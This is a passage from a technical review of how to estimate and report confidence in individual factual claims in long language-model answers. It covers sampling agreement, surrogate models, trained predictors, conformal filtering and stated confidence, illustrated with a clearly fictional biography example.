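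5. The entropy of the groups is the uncertainty for that question, and the average over the questions is the uncertainty for the claim.

If group $k$ contains $n_k$ of the four items (the original claim and three new answers), the uncertainty for question $q$ is

$$SE(q) = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{4}\ln\frac{n_k}{4}.$$

If more than half of the new answers are refusals such as "unknown", the method sets the uncertainty to its maximum.

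Re-asking can show that the medal claim is unreliable even though all five biographies repeated it. Suppose the first question is which award Varnholt received, and the new answers are the Halvorsen Medal, the Steen Prize and the Order of the Dannebrog. Grouping these with the original claim gives groups of two, one and one, so the entropy is 1.04. A second question, about the honour she received for her forecasting work, gets three different answers, none of which is the Halvorsen Medal. All four items are then in separate groups, and the entropy is at its maximum, $\ln 4$, or 1.39. The average of the two entropies is 1.21. Dividing by the maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence score of about 0.13, compared with 1.0 from counting the biographies that agree. If every new answer about her birthplace is Aarhus, claim 1 has an entropy of 0 and keeps a score of 1.

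*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a similar case with a real model. The model wrote several biographies of a historical figure that gave the same wrong profession, with a plausible life story built around it. When the researchers asked about the profession in a separate session, the model's answers were inconsistent.

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method, semantic entropy, on 21 biographies written by a 2023 version of GPT-4. The subjects had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The researchers labelled 150 claims by hand and found 45 to be false. They compared semantic entropy with two baselines: asking GPT-4 once whether a claim was likely to be true, and a version of P(True) estimated from ten replies. Semantic entropy had the highest AUROC. It also left the most accurate claims when the researchers rejected up to 20% of them, but P(True) did slightly better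 when they rejected more. With only 45 errors from 21 biographies, the test is too small to settle which method is better in general.

The mistakes came mainly from the questions, which sometimes missed the point of a claim. A good question can also have several correct answers. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. She is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so asking for her profession can produce different answers that are all true. Asking whether she was an actor avoids this but gives the answer away. The researchers suggest that the method is poorly suited to very small claims, and in their later tests it did worse than counting.

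### Is agreement evidence of truth?

The argument for scoring by agreement is that there are usually many ways to be wrong. Suppose a model doesn't know when Varnholt joined the coastal survey and picks one of ten plausible years at random. The chance that at least three of five new biographies repeat the year in the original is below 1%. If the model gives the correct year 90% of the time and the original has that year, the chance is over 99%. Agreement of three or more would then be strong evidence that the year is correct.

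But real guesses are rarely so evenly spread. If the model gives 1951 in 70% of its biographies because many similar engineers started work that year, at least three of five biographies will repeat it 84% of the time. A false claim can therefore score high, because agreement measures how concentrated the model's answers are, not whether they are correct.

Manakul and colleagues also ran the prompt version of SelfCheckGPT with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article in place of GPT-3's 20 samples. The score for detecting all false sentences rose only from 93.4 to 93.6, but the score for detecting major inaccuracies in partly accurate passages rose from 53.2 to 65.3, and the passage correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.86. The samples were almost as useful as this short reference for the easier task but clearly worse for the harder one.

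#### Shared misconceptions

Agreement can't reveal errors learned from the training text. If the claim about the Halvorsen Medal came from that text, asking again would probably produce the same claim. Farquhar and colleagues therefore aim to detect only what they call confabulations, errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

Drawing more samples doesn't help detect false claims that the model repeats in every answer. Suppose 70 of 100 claims are true and recur in every answer. Of the 30 false ones, 20 never recur and ten always do. Agreement can't separate those ten from the true claims, so AUROC is at most $(20 + 0.5 \times 10)/30$, or 0.83. If a better model eliminates 15 of the 20 errors that never recur but none of the ten that always do, its answers are more accurate, but the limit falls to $(5 + 0.5 \times 10)/15$, or 0.67, because agreement misses a larger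 share of the remaining errors.

There is some evidence that recurring errors make up a larger share of all errors in larger models. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) finds that errors that vary between samples become much less frequent as models get larger, while errors that recur in every sample stay about as frequent or increase. All four types of detection method in the study had serious difficulty detecting the recurring errors.

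#### Omissions

Varnholt's degree scored 0.4 because three biographies left it out. An omission might mean that the model is unsure of the fact, but it might only mean that the fact seemed unimportant or the answer was short. Counting only the biographies that address the claim would give the degree 2/2 and the wrong year 2/4, so the degree would correctly rank above the wrong year. But an invented detail that appears in only one other biography, and that the rest never mention, would also get a perfect score. Treating omissions as doubt catches such inventions but also flags some true, minor facts.

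The usual tests may understate this drawback. If a true claim is missing from both the samples and the Wikipedia article used for checking, the test can label it false and count it as an error the method caught. Jiang and colleagues reduced this risk on PopQA by excluding subjects with short Wikipedia pages.

#### Errors that depend on earlier text

Early errors can also make later claims agree across answers. If all the biographies begin with the same wrong profession, details such as an employer or a prize may recur because they follow from it. A user who sees ten claims with high agreement may have much less evidence than it seems, because one early mistake could explain them all. Claims within a single biography fit together for the same reason, so a lack of contradictions is weak evidence that they are true.

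Asking about each claim reduces this dependence only if the prompt leaves out the earlier text. Farquhar and colleagues include the biography up to that point, which makes clear what the question is about but also leaves any earlier error in the prompt. Fan and colleagues omit the earlier text. Neither approach helps if the model gives the same wrong answer even when asked the question alone. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that such errors often differ between models, so a second model may disagree with an answer that the first one always repeats.

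## 2023 to 2026: second models, calibration data and error guarantees

Repeated answers from one model can't expose an error that the model makes every time. A user can get further evidence from a second model, whose probabilities may be available, or from earlier answers that somebody has checked.

### Probabilities from a second model

In November 2023, token probabilities were available for the open model Llama 2 but not for GPT-4 or Claude 1.3. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) therefore uses surrogate scoring, which takes the answer from one model and the confidence from another. Both models answer the same multiple-choice question, and GPT-4's answer gets the probability that Llama 2 gave to its own choice.

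The surrogate's score doesn't depend on GPT-4's answer. If GPT-4 answers B and Llama 2 gives C a probability of 0.9, B still gets a score of 0.9. The score therefore measures how hard the question is, which makes it closer to P(IK) than to confidence in a particular answer. It works to the extent that the same questions are hard for both models. The correlation between which questions GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B got right was 0.39, compared with 0.19 for the smaller Llama 2 13B, which was also the weaker surrogate.

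The researchers also mixed the surrogate's score $C_S$ with the main model's stated confidence $C_M$:

$$C = (1-\alpha)\,C_M + \alpha\,C_S.$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$, the best value for GPT-4, a stated confidence of 0.9 and a surrogate probability of 0.6 give a combined score of 0.78. The table shows average AUROC over 12 sets of up to 250 questions each, on subjects including law, medicine, chemistry and common misconceptions.

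| Score | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.514 | 0.637 | 0.646 |
| Surrogate (Llama 2 70B) | 0.708 | 0.671 | 0.657 |
| Stated confidence, surrogate breaks ties | 0.708 | 0.683 | 0.692 |
| Mixture with the best $\alpha$ | 0.709 | 0.687 | 0.699 |

The surrogate alone helped GPT-3.5 a lot and GPT-4 hardly at all. Most of the gain for GPT-4 came from breaking ties. GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 for half of the questions and used only eight different values, while Llama 2 produced 1,456. Giving the surrogate a weight of just 0.001 was enough to order the tied answers better.

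Sampling GPT-4 five times and combining its stated confidences, as Xiong and colleagues had done, gave a higher AUROC (0.719) than the mixture but cost more. Adding the surrogate to this method raised the AUROC to 0.741.

Shrivastava and colleagues did not test long answers. For the Varnholt biography, an open surrogate model would have to score each claim, for example with P(True), and a small model with no information about Danish hydrologists might give all five claims low scores. If both models had been trained on the same mistaken source about the Halvorsen Medal, the surrogate would also give the false claim a high score.

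### Predictors trained on checked answers

Someone with a few hundred or a few thousand checked answers can train a small model to predict whether a new answer is correct. This requires only text from the target model. Three such methods differ in the predictor's input and in what it is trained to predict.

| Method | Inputs | Training target | Text tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRICOT (2024) | Text of the question and answer | Accuracy on similar questions | Short answers |
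| Pedapati and colleagues (2024) | Agreement between replies to altered prompts | Whether the answer resembles the reference | Answers of a few words, and summaries |
| Mbacke and colleagues (2026) | Existing confidence scores, and accuracy on similar questions | Whether the answer is correct | Short and multiple-choice answers |

*Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) introduced APRICOT, which trains DeBERTa, a small language model, to predict how often another language model answers similar questions correctly. An embedding model groups the questions, and each question's target is the share of its group that the answering model got right. If it answered six of ten questions about Danish engineers correctly, all ten get a target of 0.6, including the four it got wrong. DeBERTa was trained on about 12,000 examples, each with a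 question and the model's answer. The input could also include the answering model's reasoning and stated confidence.

For GPT-3.5, APRICOT had an AUROC of 0.72 on TriviaQA and 0.81 on CoQA, compared with 0.63 and 0.54 for the best stated confidence and 0.69 and 0.70 for the average token probability. Stated confidence was better calibrated on TriviaQA, with an ECE of about 0.01 compared with 0.06 for APRICOT. Training APRICOT on group accuracy gave better calibration than training it on whether each answer was right (0.06 compared with 0.14 on TriviaQA). The predictor did fairly well even when given only the question, so it had partly learned which types of question GPT-3.5 tends to get wrong, which is of little use for choosing between claims in one biography.

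Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, gave their predictor numbers instead of text. They changed each prompt in ways that should not affect the answer:

- They translated it into French and back.
- They reordered some of its sentences.
- They repeated a sentence that contained a name.
- They removed common words such as "the".

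They collected five replies to each version and five to the original, then counted the distinct meanings and measured how many words the replies shared. For replies of at least two sentences, they also checked whether one part contradicted another. A logistic regression turns these features $f_k$ into a score,

$$C = \sigma\Bigl(w_0 + \sum_k w_k f_k\Bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

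with weights $w$ learned from 1,000 labelled answers. On four question-answering datasets, the AUROC for GPT-4 was between 0.91 and 0.96, two to five points above the best alternative. With 250 labelled answers it was still at least 0.89. A predictor trained on Llama 2's answers worked almost as well on GPT-4's answers to the same dataset, which means that users may not need new labels for every model. The researchers did not test whether a predictor transfers to a different dataset.

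The prompts mostly asked for fewer than five words. On summaries of news articles, results ranged from 0.77 for the model Pegasus to 0.57 for the model BART. The BART result was slightly worse than that from measuring word overlap between samples. The labels for summaries are also crude, because a summary counted as correct if it shared enough words with a reference, and one with a single wrong year could easily pass.

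The newest of the three uses earlier confidence scores as inputs. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) point out that anyone who deploys a model has to test it on labelled questions first, and that those labels usually go unused afterwards. They split the labelled questions into two parts. For each new question, their method finds the 20 most similar questions in the first part, the reference set, and records how similar they are and which ones the model answered correctly. They use the second part to train a classifier on these figures together with existing scores such as semantic entropy. The classifier is a logistic regression or a random forest (an average of many decision trees), whichever ranks answers better in validation.

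The table gives their results for GPT-4.1. "Sampling" is the best of three scores that compare 20 extra replies, and "rescaled" is stated confidence after the adjustment described in the next subsection.

| Dataset | AUROC: stated | AUROC: sampling | AUROC: classifier | ECE: stated | ECE: rescaled | ECE: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.770 | 0.069 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
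| Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.774 | 0.322 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| SciQ | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.911 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.325 | 0.183 | 0.040 |

The classifier ranked answers best on all four datasets, but often by only one or two points. Much of its benefit is that the user doesn't have to know in advance whether stated confidence or sampling will work better. A version without the 20 extra replies did much worse on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, with an AUROC of 0.667.

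APRICOT did very badly in this comparison, with AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.54 across three versions of GPT-4.1. Its ECE on SciQ reached 0.97, which is possible only if nearly every score was at the wrong end of the scale. Mbacke and colleagues used APRICOT's default settings and say that tuning it for each task would probably help. The result is therefore better evidence that APRICOT is fragile than that an answer's text is uninformative.

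None of these experiments scored claims inside long answers. The same approach could work there, with counts, closeness and stated confidence as inputs and checked claims as training data, but it would need more labels. Thirty claims from one biography share a subject and often an error, so 300 claims from ten biographies contain less information than 300 claims from 300 biographies. A fair test would have to keep all the claims from one answer together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the predictor could learn which people the model often gets wrong, and the test would overstate how well it detects false claims.

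### Recalibration

The simplest use of labelled data is to correct the numbers and leave their order alone. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues applied to classifiers, also works on a stated confidence $p$. The method converts $p$ to a logit, divides it by a constant $\tau$ and converts it back:

$$q = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

With $\tau = 3$, a stated confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.73 and one of 0.8 becomes 0.61. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, this adjustment cut the ECE of GPT-4.1's stated confidence from 0.322 to 0.016. The AUROC stayed at 0.715 because the adjustment didn't change the order of the answers by confidence.

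Dividing the logit by $\tau$ can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it. If a model assigns 0.9 to answers that are right 40% of the time, no value of $\tau$ will correct the score, which may be why the ECE on SimpleQA only fell to 0.183. Platt scaling, which Ulmer and colleagues used as a baseline for token probabilities, computes $q = \sigma(ap+b)$ and fits both $a$ and $b$ to labelled examples. The constant $b$ can shift all the scores below 0.5.

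Both corrections depend on new text resembling the labelled text. A user who fits $\tau$ to trivia answers has no reason to expect calibrated scores for claims in a biography.

### Deleting doubtful claims

A program can use scores for individual claims to revise an answer before the user reads it. It splits the answer into claims, deletes those that score below a threshold and has a language model write a new answer from the rest. This is often called uncertainty-aware decoding, although it changes the finished text rather than how the model picks tokens.

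If the program filters the Varnholt biography using the earlier counts of supporting biographies and a threshold of 0.5, it removes her degree and the year 1951. The new text might read, "Ilse Varnholt, who was born in Aarhus, developed a method for forecasting storm surges and received the Halvorsen Medal." The false claim about the medal remains, and the shorter text looks more careful than the original.

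The rewriting step can introduce errors. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instructed GPT-4 to use only the facts supplied and, if there were none, to reply that it didn't know enough. They assume GPT-4 neither adds nor drops claims, and suggest showing the list of claims next to the text so users can check.

In one example, GPT-4 wrote about the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy. The filter removed his date of birth and three supposed award nominations but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*. It removed every claim about the athlete Luis Guillermo Rivera, and the reply became a suggestion to use a search engine. The same procedure works on mathematics if each step counts as a claim. When GPT-4 was asked to add three powers of $i$, it evaluated one wrongly, and the filter deleted that step and left a correct but unfinished solution.

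### Choosing the threshold from an error target

Conformal prediction, a statistical technique for attaching guarantees to any predictor, replaces the arbitrary threshold of 0.5 with one chosen from labelled data. Mohri and Hashimoto apply it to filtered text. For example, a user might have 99 answers with every claim checked, and accept a 10% chance that a filtered answer still contains an error.

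The first step is to find the lowest safe threshold, $r_i$, for each of the 99 answers. If the filter keeps only claims that score above the threshold, $r_i$ is the score of the highest-scoring false claim in answer $i$, or 0 if the answer has no false claims. The table shows this calculation for the Varnholt biography with two sets of scores. The counts come from the earlier example, and the scores from re-asking are partly invented.

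| Claim | Truth | Counting | Re-asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Born in Aarhus | True | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2. Studied civil engineering | True | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3. Joined the survey in 1951 | False | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4. Developed a storm surge method | True | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 5. Received the Halvorsen Medal | False | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| Lowest safe threshold $r$ | | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Claims left at that threshold | | None | 1, 2 and 4 |

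A single false claim with a high score determines $r$. With the counts, removing the claim about the medal requires removing the whole biography.

Next, sort the 99 values of $r_i$ and use the 90th smallest as the threshold, $\hat q$, for all new answers. The argument for this choice is short:

1. A new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, $r_{\text{new}}$, which nobody knows because nobody has checked its claims. If $r_{\text{new}} \le \hat q$, the filter removes every false claim.
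2. Imagine all 100 values sorted together. If the new answer comes from the same source as the others, its value is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions (ignoring ties).
3. It is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99 exactly when it is in one of the first 90 positions. The probability of that is 90/100.

For $n$ labelled answers and an error target $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest value, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up. Then

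$$P(r_{\text{new}} \le \hat q) \;\ge\; \frac{k}{n+1} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha.$$

Without ties, the chance of an error-free answer is also at most $1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$, or 0.91 here, so the method deletes little more than the target requires for a given set of scores. A 10% target needs at least nine labelled answers, because with fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$ and the only safe choice is to delete everything.

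The proof doesn't depend on what the scores mean, so they don't have to be calibrated, and even random numbers would meet the target. Bad scores put false claims near the top more often, which raises $\hat q$ and deletes more of the text.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that, over random draws of the labelled answers and the new prompt, at least 90% of filtered answers contain no false claim. An answer with no claims left counts as containing no false claim. The guarantee doesn't give each remaining claim a 90% chance of being true, and it doesn't apply to any particular answer.

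The 90% is also an average over possible sets of labelled answers, but a user has one set and keeps using the threshold it produced. With 99 labelled answers and no ties, the true success rate for a given threshold has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky user could have a rate of 85%. In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, which used only 25 answers to set the threshold and 25 to test it, measured success rates had a standard deviation of about 9 points.

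The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the 99 labelled cases and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. This holds if all 100 prompts are random draws from the same stream and go through the same model, decomposition and scoring. It fails if users start asking about different subjects. It can also fail if the provider updates the model behind an API, which a user with black-box access may not notice.

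The labellers decide what counts as "false". Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims with Google, accepted subjective claims and rejected unverifiable ones. An automatic checker can supply the labels instead, but the guarantee then applies to that checker's verdicts.

At the *HalluHard* rate of five minutes a claim, checking 99 answers with twelve claims each would take 99 hours. Because $r_i$ depends only on the highest-scoring false claim, a labeller can save time by checking each answer's claims from the highest score down and stopping at the first false one.

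### How much text is lost

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. Their best practical score counted how many of five extra answers supported a claim and used stated confidence to break ties. Filtering raised the share of biographies without errors from about 25% to about 80%. It removed around half of the claims overall, and most individual biographies lost a similar share. On Natural Questions and a set of maths problems, about 75% of answers were already free of errors. Raising that by 15 percentage points required removing a quarter of the claims for Natural Questions and a tenth for maths.

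Requiring only that most of the remaining claims be true (70% for biographies) saved little text.

Meeting stricter error targets means withholding much more of the output. Two studies from autumn 2026 looked at models that answer from retrieved documents, where a claim counts as correct if the evidence supports it. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers questions that require facts from several documents, and *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) covers systems that decide for themselves what to search for. The ranges in the table cover different combinations of model and dataset.

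| Source | Target | Claims kept | Answers with any claims left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Factuality Control | 90% | 20–60% | 32–78% |
| Conformal Factuality Control | 95% | 4–31% | 10–51% |
| Adaptive Retrieval | 95% | 11–43% | 17–60% |

The last column matters because empty answers count as correct. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, the filter left any text in only 17% of GPT-6 Luna's answers to Natural Questions, and 89% of those were fully supported. Counting the 83% that were empty raises the success rate to 98%, which is above the target, but 11% of the non-empty answers contained an unsupported claim. The guarantee would still hold if that figure were 29%, because only 5% of all answers would then contain errors.

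For this reason, a success rate should always come with a measure of how many claims were kept. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) reports both the share of answers left with no false claims and the average share of claims kept.

Mohri and Hashimoto's proof also covers filters that, as the threshold rises, make a claim vaguer instead of deleting it. For example, changing "in 1951" to "in the 1950s" would make the claim about Varnholt's career true while keeping it informative.

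### Why the average says little about one topic

One of two weaknesses that Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) identify in earlier filtering methods is that the guarantee doesn't hold separately for each kind of prompt. For example, if 80% of prompts are about well-known people and 20% about obscure ones, a single threshold might leave 98% of the first group's answers free of errors but only 58% of the second's. The average is 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee, but someone who asks only about obscure people would find errors in 42% of filtered answers.

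One response is to guarantee the error rate within groups chosen in advance, such as bands of popularity. The simplest version sets a separate threshold for each group, which leaves less labelled data for each threshold. If 99 answers cover ten groups, each group has about ten, and a 10% target then requires the highest of the ten values of $r_i$ as the threshold. One false claim with a high confidence score could raise that threshold enough to remove every claim from every answer in the group. Groups also help only if they capture the differences that affect the error rate. A guarantee for obscure people in general could still hold while the error rate for hydrologists is high. An exact guarantee for each individual prompt is impossible without further assumptions, as Cherian and colleagues acknowledge.

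Their other response is to let the target vary. A 90% target may remove all the text for a difficult prompt, so the method can keep more of it and attach a weaker guarantee. A biography of a famous engineer might come with a 90% guarantee and Varnholt's with a 60% guarantee. The user gets a readable answer in both cases and a warning about the second. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) also adapts the filter to the prompt.

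## From 2024: confidence stated inside long text

Scoring every claim from repeated answers takes many requests. Asking the model to state its confidence inside the long answer, or to rate the finished answer afterwards, takes only one or two.

### Three kinds of prompt

One kind of prompt asks for a number after each sentence. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, use whole numbers from 0 (probably wrong) to 10 (very probably right). With invented scores, the Varnholt biography might read:

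> Ilse Varnholt was born in Aarhus and studied civil engineering (9). She joined the Danish coastal survey in 1951 and later developed a method for forecasting storm surges (6). She received the Halvorsen Medal (8).

The sentence with the wrong year has a confidence score of 6, but the user can't tell from the score whether to doubt the year or the storm surge method.

Another kind of method gives the model finished text to rate. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), the model receives a numbered list of claims and is told to write one to three sentences of reasoning about each, followed by a score from 0 to 100. The five claims about Varnholt might get 95, 80, 45, 85 and 90, which would flag the year but not the medal. This method needs a separate step to split the text into claims, but it works on any text, including text that a person has edited or another model has written.

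The last kind asks for hedging phrases:

> Ilse Varnholt was born in Aarhus and studied civil engineering. I am not sure when she joined the Danish coastal survey, but she later developed a method for forecasting storm surges. She probably received the Halvorsen Medal.

This version is the easiest to read but the hardest to score. The first hedge replaces the false claim, so it leaves no year to check. Scoring also requires converting "probably" into a number, as Tian and colleagues did with their survey.

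Small differences in wording can also change what the number is supposed to mean. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) has one prompt that asks how likely each sentence is to be factually correct, and another that asks how certain the model is internally, whether or not the sentence is correct. The second matches a goal called faithful calibration. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), the faithfulness of a reply with $L$ sentences is

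$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(s_l) - \mathrm{conf}(s_l)\bigr|,$$

where $\mathrm{dec}$ is how decisive sentence $s_l$ sounds to a reader and $\mathrm{conf}$ is the model's internal confidence in it. Suppose sample agreement stands in for internal confidence. The three original sentences about Varnholt had agreement of 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, and all three sound fully decisive, so $F$ is $1 - 1.2/3$, or 0.6. The false sentence about the medal doesn't lower the score at all, because the model repeats it every time. A faithful reply can therefore still be wrong, and someone who wants to find errors needs the first prompt.

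### How well untrained models do

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), Meyer, Rossi and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on the same 100 TriviaQA questions. In one reply, each model gave a short answer and its confidence. The researchers then asked, in a second request, for the probability that this answer was true, and repeated the question in three more requests to measure agreement. They checked every apparent error by hand and dropped one disputed question.

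| Score | DeepSeek AUROC | DeepSeek ECE | Sonnet AUROC | Sonnet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence given with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| Later rating of the answer | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.959 | 0.075 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.144 |
| Average of the first and third | 0.973 | 0.032 | 0.926 | 0.075 |

These AUROCs are far higher than those from the first prompting studies of 2023. Agreement between replies did badly mainly because the models repeated their mistakes. Four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers appeared in all three extra replies, so agreement's AUROC could be at most $(5 + 0.5 \times 4)/9$, or 0.78, close to the measured 0.765.

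The sample is small, with only nine errors, so moving one error from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes AUROC by 0.11. The gap between stated confidence and agreement is larger than that, but the differences between the two kinds of stated confidence are not. Averaging stated confidence with agreement also gave no statistically reliable gain.

Labeling errors mattered too. Automatic marking had counted four correct DeepSeek answers and three correct Sonnet answers as wrong, for example because an answer gave only a surname. Marking a correct, high-confidence answer as wrong makes the model look overconfident.

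Meyer and colleagues then kept the answers fixed and reworded the request for a later rating. One version asked for the probability of being correct on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other for the probability of being incorrect. Compared with the original wording, scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Rewording improved DeepSeek's AUROC in one case and lowered Sonnet's in both. A user who sets a threshold should therefore keep the exact prompt used to set it.

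The test on longer text was much smaller. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim. Sonnet 5 then compared the claims with Wikipedia without seeing the confidences. It labelled 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers checked those labels and found that 15 were wrong. After these corrections, 83 of the 100 claims were supported, five were contradicted and 12 couldn't be decided. Average confidence was 0.919 for supported claims and 0.830 for contradicted ones, and the AUROC was 0.884.

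Both averages are above 0.8, so a threshold of 0.8 could miss many of the errors. One of the five contradicted claims had a confidence of at least 0.90, but five errors are too few to say much about how well confidence separates correct claims from incorrect ones. The researchers didn't check the "supported" labels by hand, so they may have missed some errors. DeepSeek could also choose which five facts to state, and it may have avoided obscure ones that a full biography would include.

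### Hedging without training

There is more evidence on hedging phrases, although it comes from older models. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains about 4,000 long-answer questions on people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Each question lists the facts to include, such as a film's director and running time, so that different models cover the same points. The dataset also has more than 20,000 short questions, each about one of these facts.

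They first asked a model each short question five times. A fact counted as unknown if all five answers were wrong. They then requested the long answer, with an explicit instruction to express uncertainty wherever the model was unsure, and calculated two rates:

$$\text{flagging rate} = \frac{\text{unknown facts hedged}}{\text{all unknown facts}}, \qquad \text{hedge accuracy} = \frac{\text{unknown facts hedged}}{\text{all facts hedged}}.$$

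If a model doesn't know Varnholt's year or medal, and hedges about the year and her degree, both rates are 1/2.

None of the ten models flagged more than 6% of unknown facts in long answers. GPT-4 flagged 6.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.0%. Hedge accuracy ranged from 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 58% for Qwen2-7B, so most models' hedges were usually about facts counted as known. However, a fact counted as known if the model got it right just once in five answers, so this measure treats reasonable doubt about a fact the model gets wrong four times out of five as a mistake. The flagging rates don't have this problem, since they cover only facts that the model never got right.

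### Are the numbers just rhetoric?

Meyer and colleagues warn that stated confidence may reflect learned rhetoric instead of internal uncertainty. A model trained on human writing could learn to produce "90%" where a person would, regardless of the quality of its own answer.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for such a connection in the model's activations. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on TriviaQA. Their prompt contained a question and the model's answer, then a line break, then the request for a confidence rating. A language model reads from left to right, so whatever it computes at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. The researchers intervened in several ways:

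- They pushed the activations at the line break towards those typical of high or low confidence. The rating moved in the same direction, while the same push one token later had no effect.
- They copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence answer into the processing of a high-confidence one. The rating fell, even though the question and answer hadn't changed.
- They stopped the position that produces the rating from reading the question and answer directly, which did no more than a control intervention. With a short prompt, stopping it from reading the line break instead changed up to 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for the control.

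The model seems to evaluate the answer while reading it, store the result just after the answer and retrieve it when asked. The stored activations explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that the model makes up a number at the end, but it doesn't show that the number is accurate. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 in this experiment, slightly below the 0.75 for average token probability. A model could also store misleading confidence, for example by treating every claim about an award as certain.

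Two other studies from spring 2026 suggest that models contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) studied three families of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, a linear formula applied to the activations predicted how often the model answered a question correctly, with a correlation of 0.80. Another formula predicted the stated confidence. The two formulas relied on almost unrelated directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

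The similarity between related measures of the two directions depended on the prompt. It reached up to 0.26 when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, and fell as low as −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated itself in one reply. In the tests by Meyer and colleagues, a later rating ranked answers better only for Sonnet, although these similarities might suggest keeping answers and ratings separate. The two studies are only loosely comparable because Miao and Ungar requested the separate rating without an answer.

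Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of two 3-billion-parameter models that raise confidence in wrong answers. They replaced each wrong answer in the prompt with the right one and traced which components responded. Adjusting ten components cut ECE on short PopQA questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the other. ECE measures calibration, so these results don't show whether the scores also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

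*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes these findings as a "readout failure", in which the information exists but doesn't reach the text. All three studies of activations used short answers or exam-style problems. It is unknown whether a model stores a separate evaluation of each claim in a biography, so the 6 after Varnholt's second sentence might reflect the year, the storm surge method or both.

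### Training for a reader's forecasts

If the information is already inside the model, training might improve how the model reports it. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band and colleagues rewarded a model for text that helps a reader make good predictions. A reader sees text $z$, then gets a related question $x$ and assigns a probability to each possible answer. If $y$ is the correct answer and $f(x,z)_y$ is the probability it received, the reward is

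$$R = \ln f(x,z)_y.$$

Suppose a text says when Varnholt joined the coastal survey, and the correct answer is 1954. If the text gives only 1951, the reader might assign 1954 a probability of just 0.01, for a reward of −4.6. If it gives 1951 with 60% confidence and mentions 1954 as a possibility, the reader might assign 1954 a probability of 0.3, for a reward of −1.2. If 1951 had been right, the blunt text would have earned almost 0 and the hedged one −0.5, a much smaller difference than when 1951 is wrong.

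The logarithmic reward is highest on average when the text conveys a claim's true probability. If a claim is true with probability $p$ and the text leads the reader to believe it with probability $q$, the average reward is $p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$. Its slope with respect to $q$ is $\frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{1-q}$, which is zero only when $q = p$.

Training had two stages, both applied to Llama 2 7B:

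1. The model wrote many paragraphs on each topic. A commercial language model summarised them into one, turning the frequency of each claim into a statement of confidence, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama on the summaries. If 90% of the paragraphs gave the same answer, the summary might say "90%" or "almost certain".
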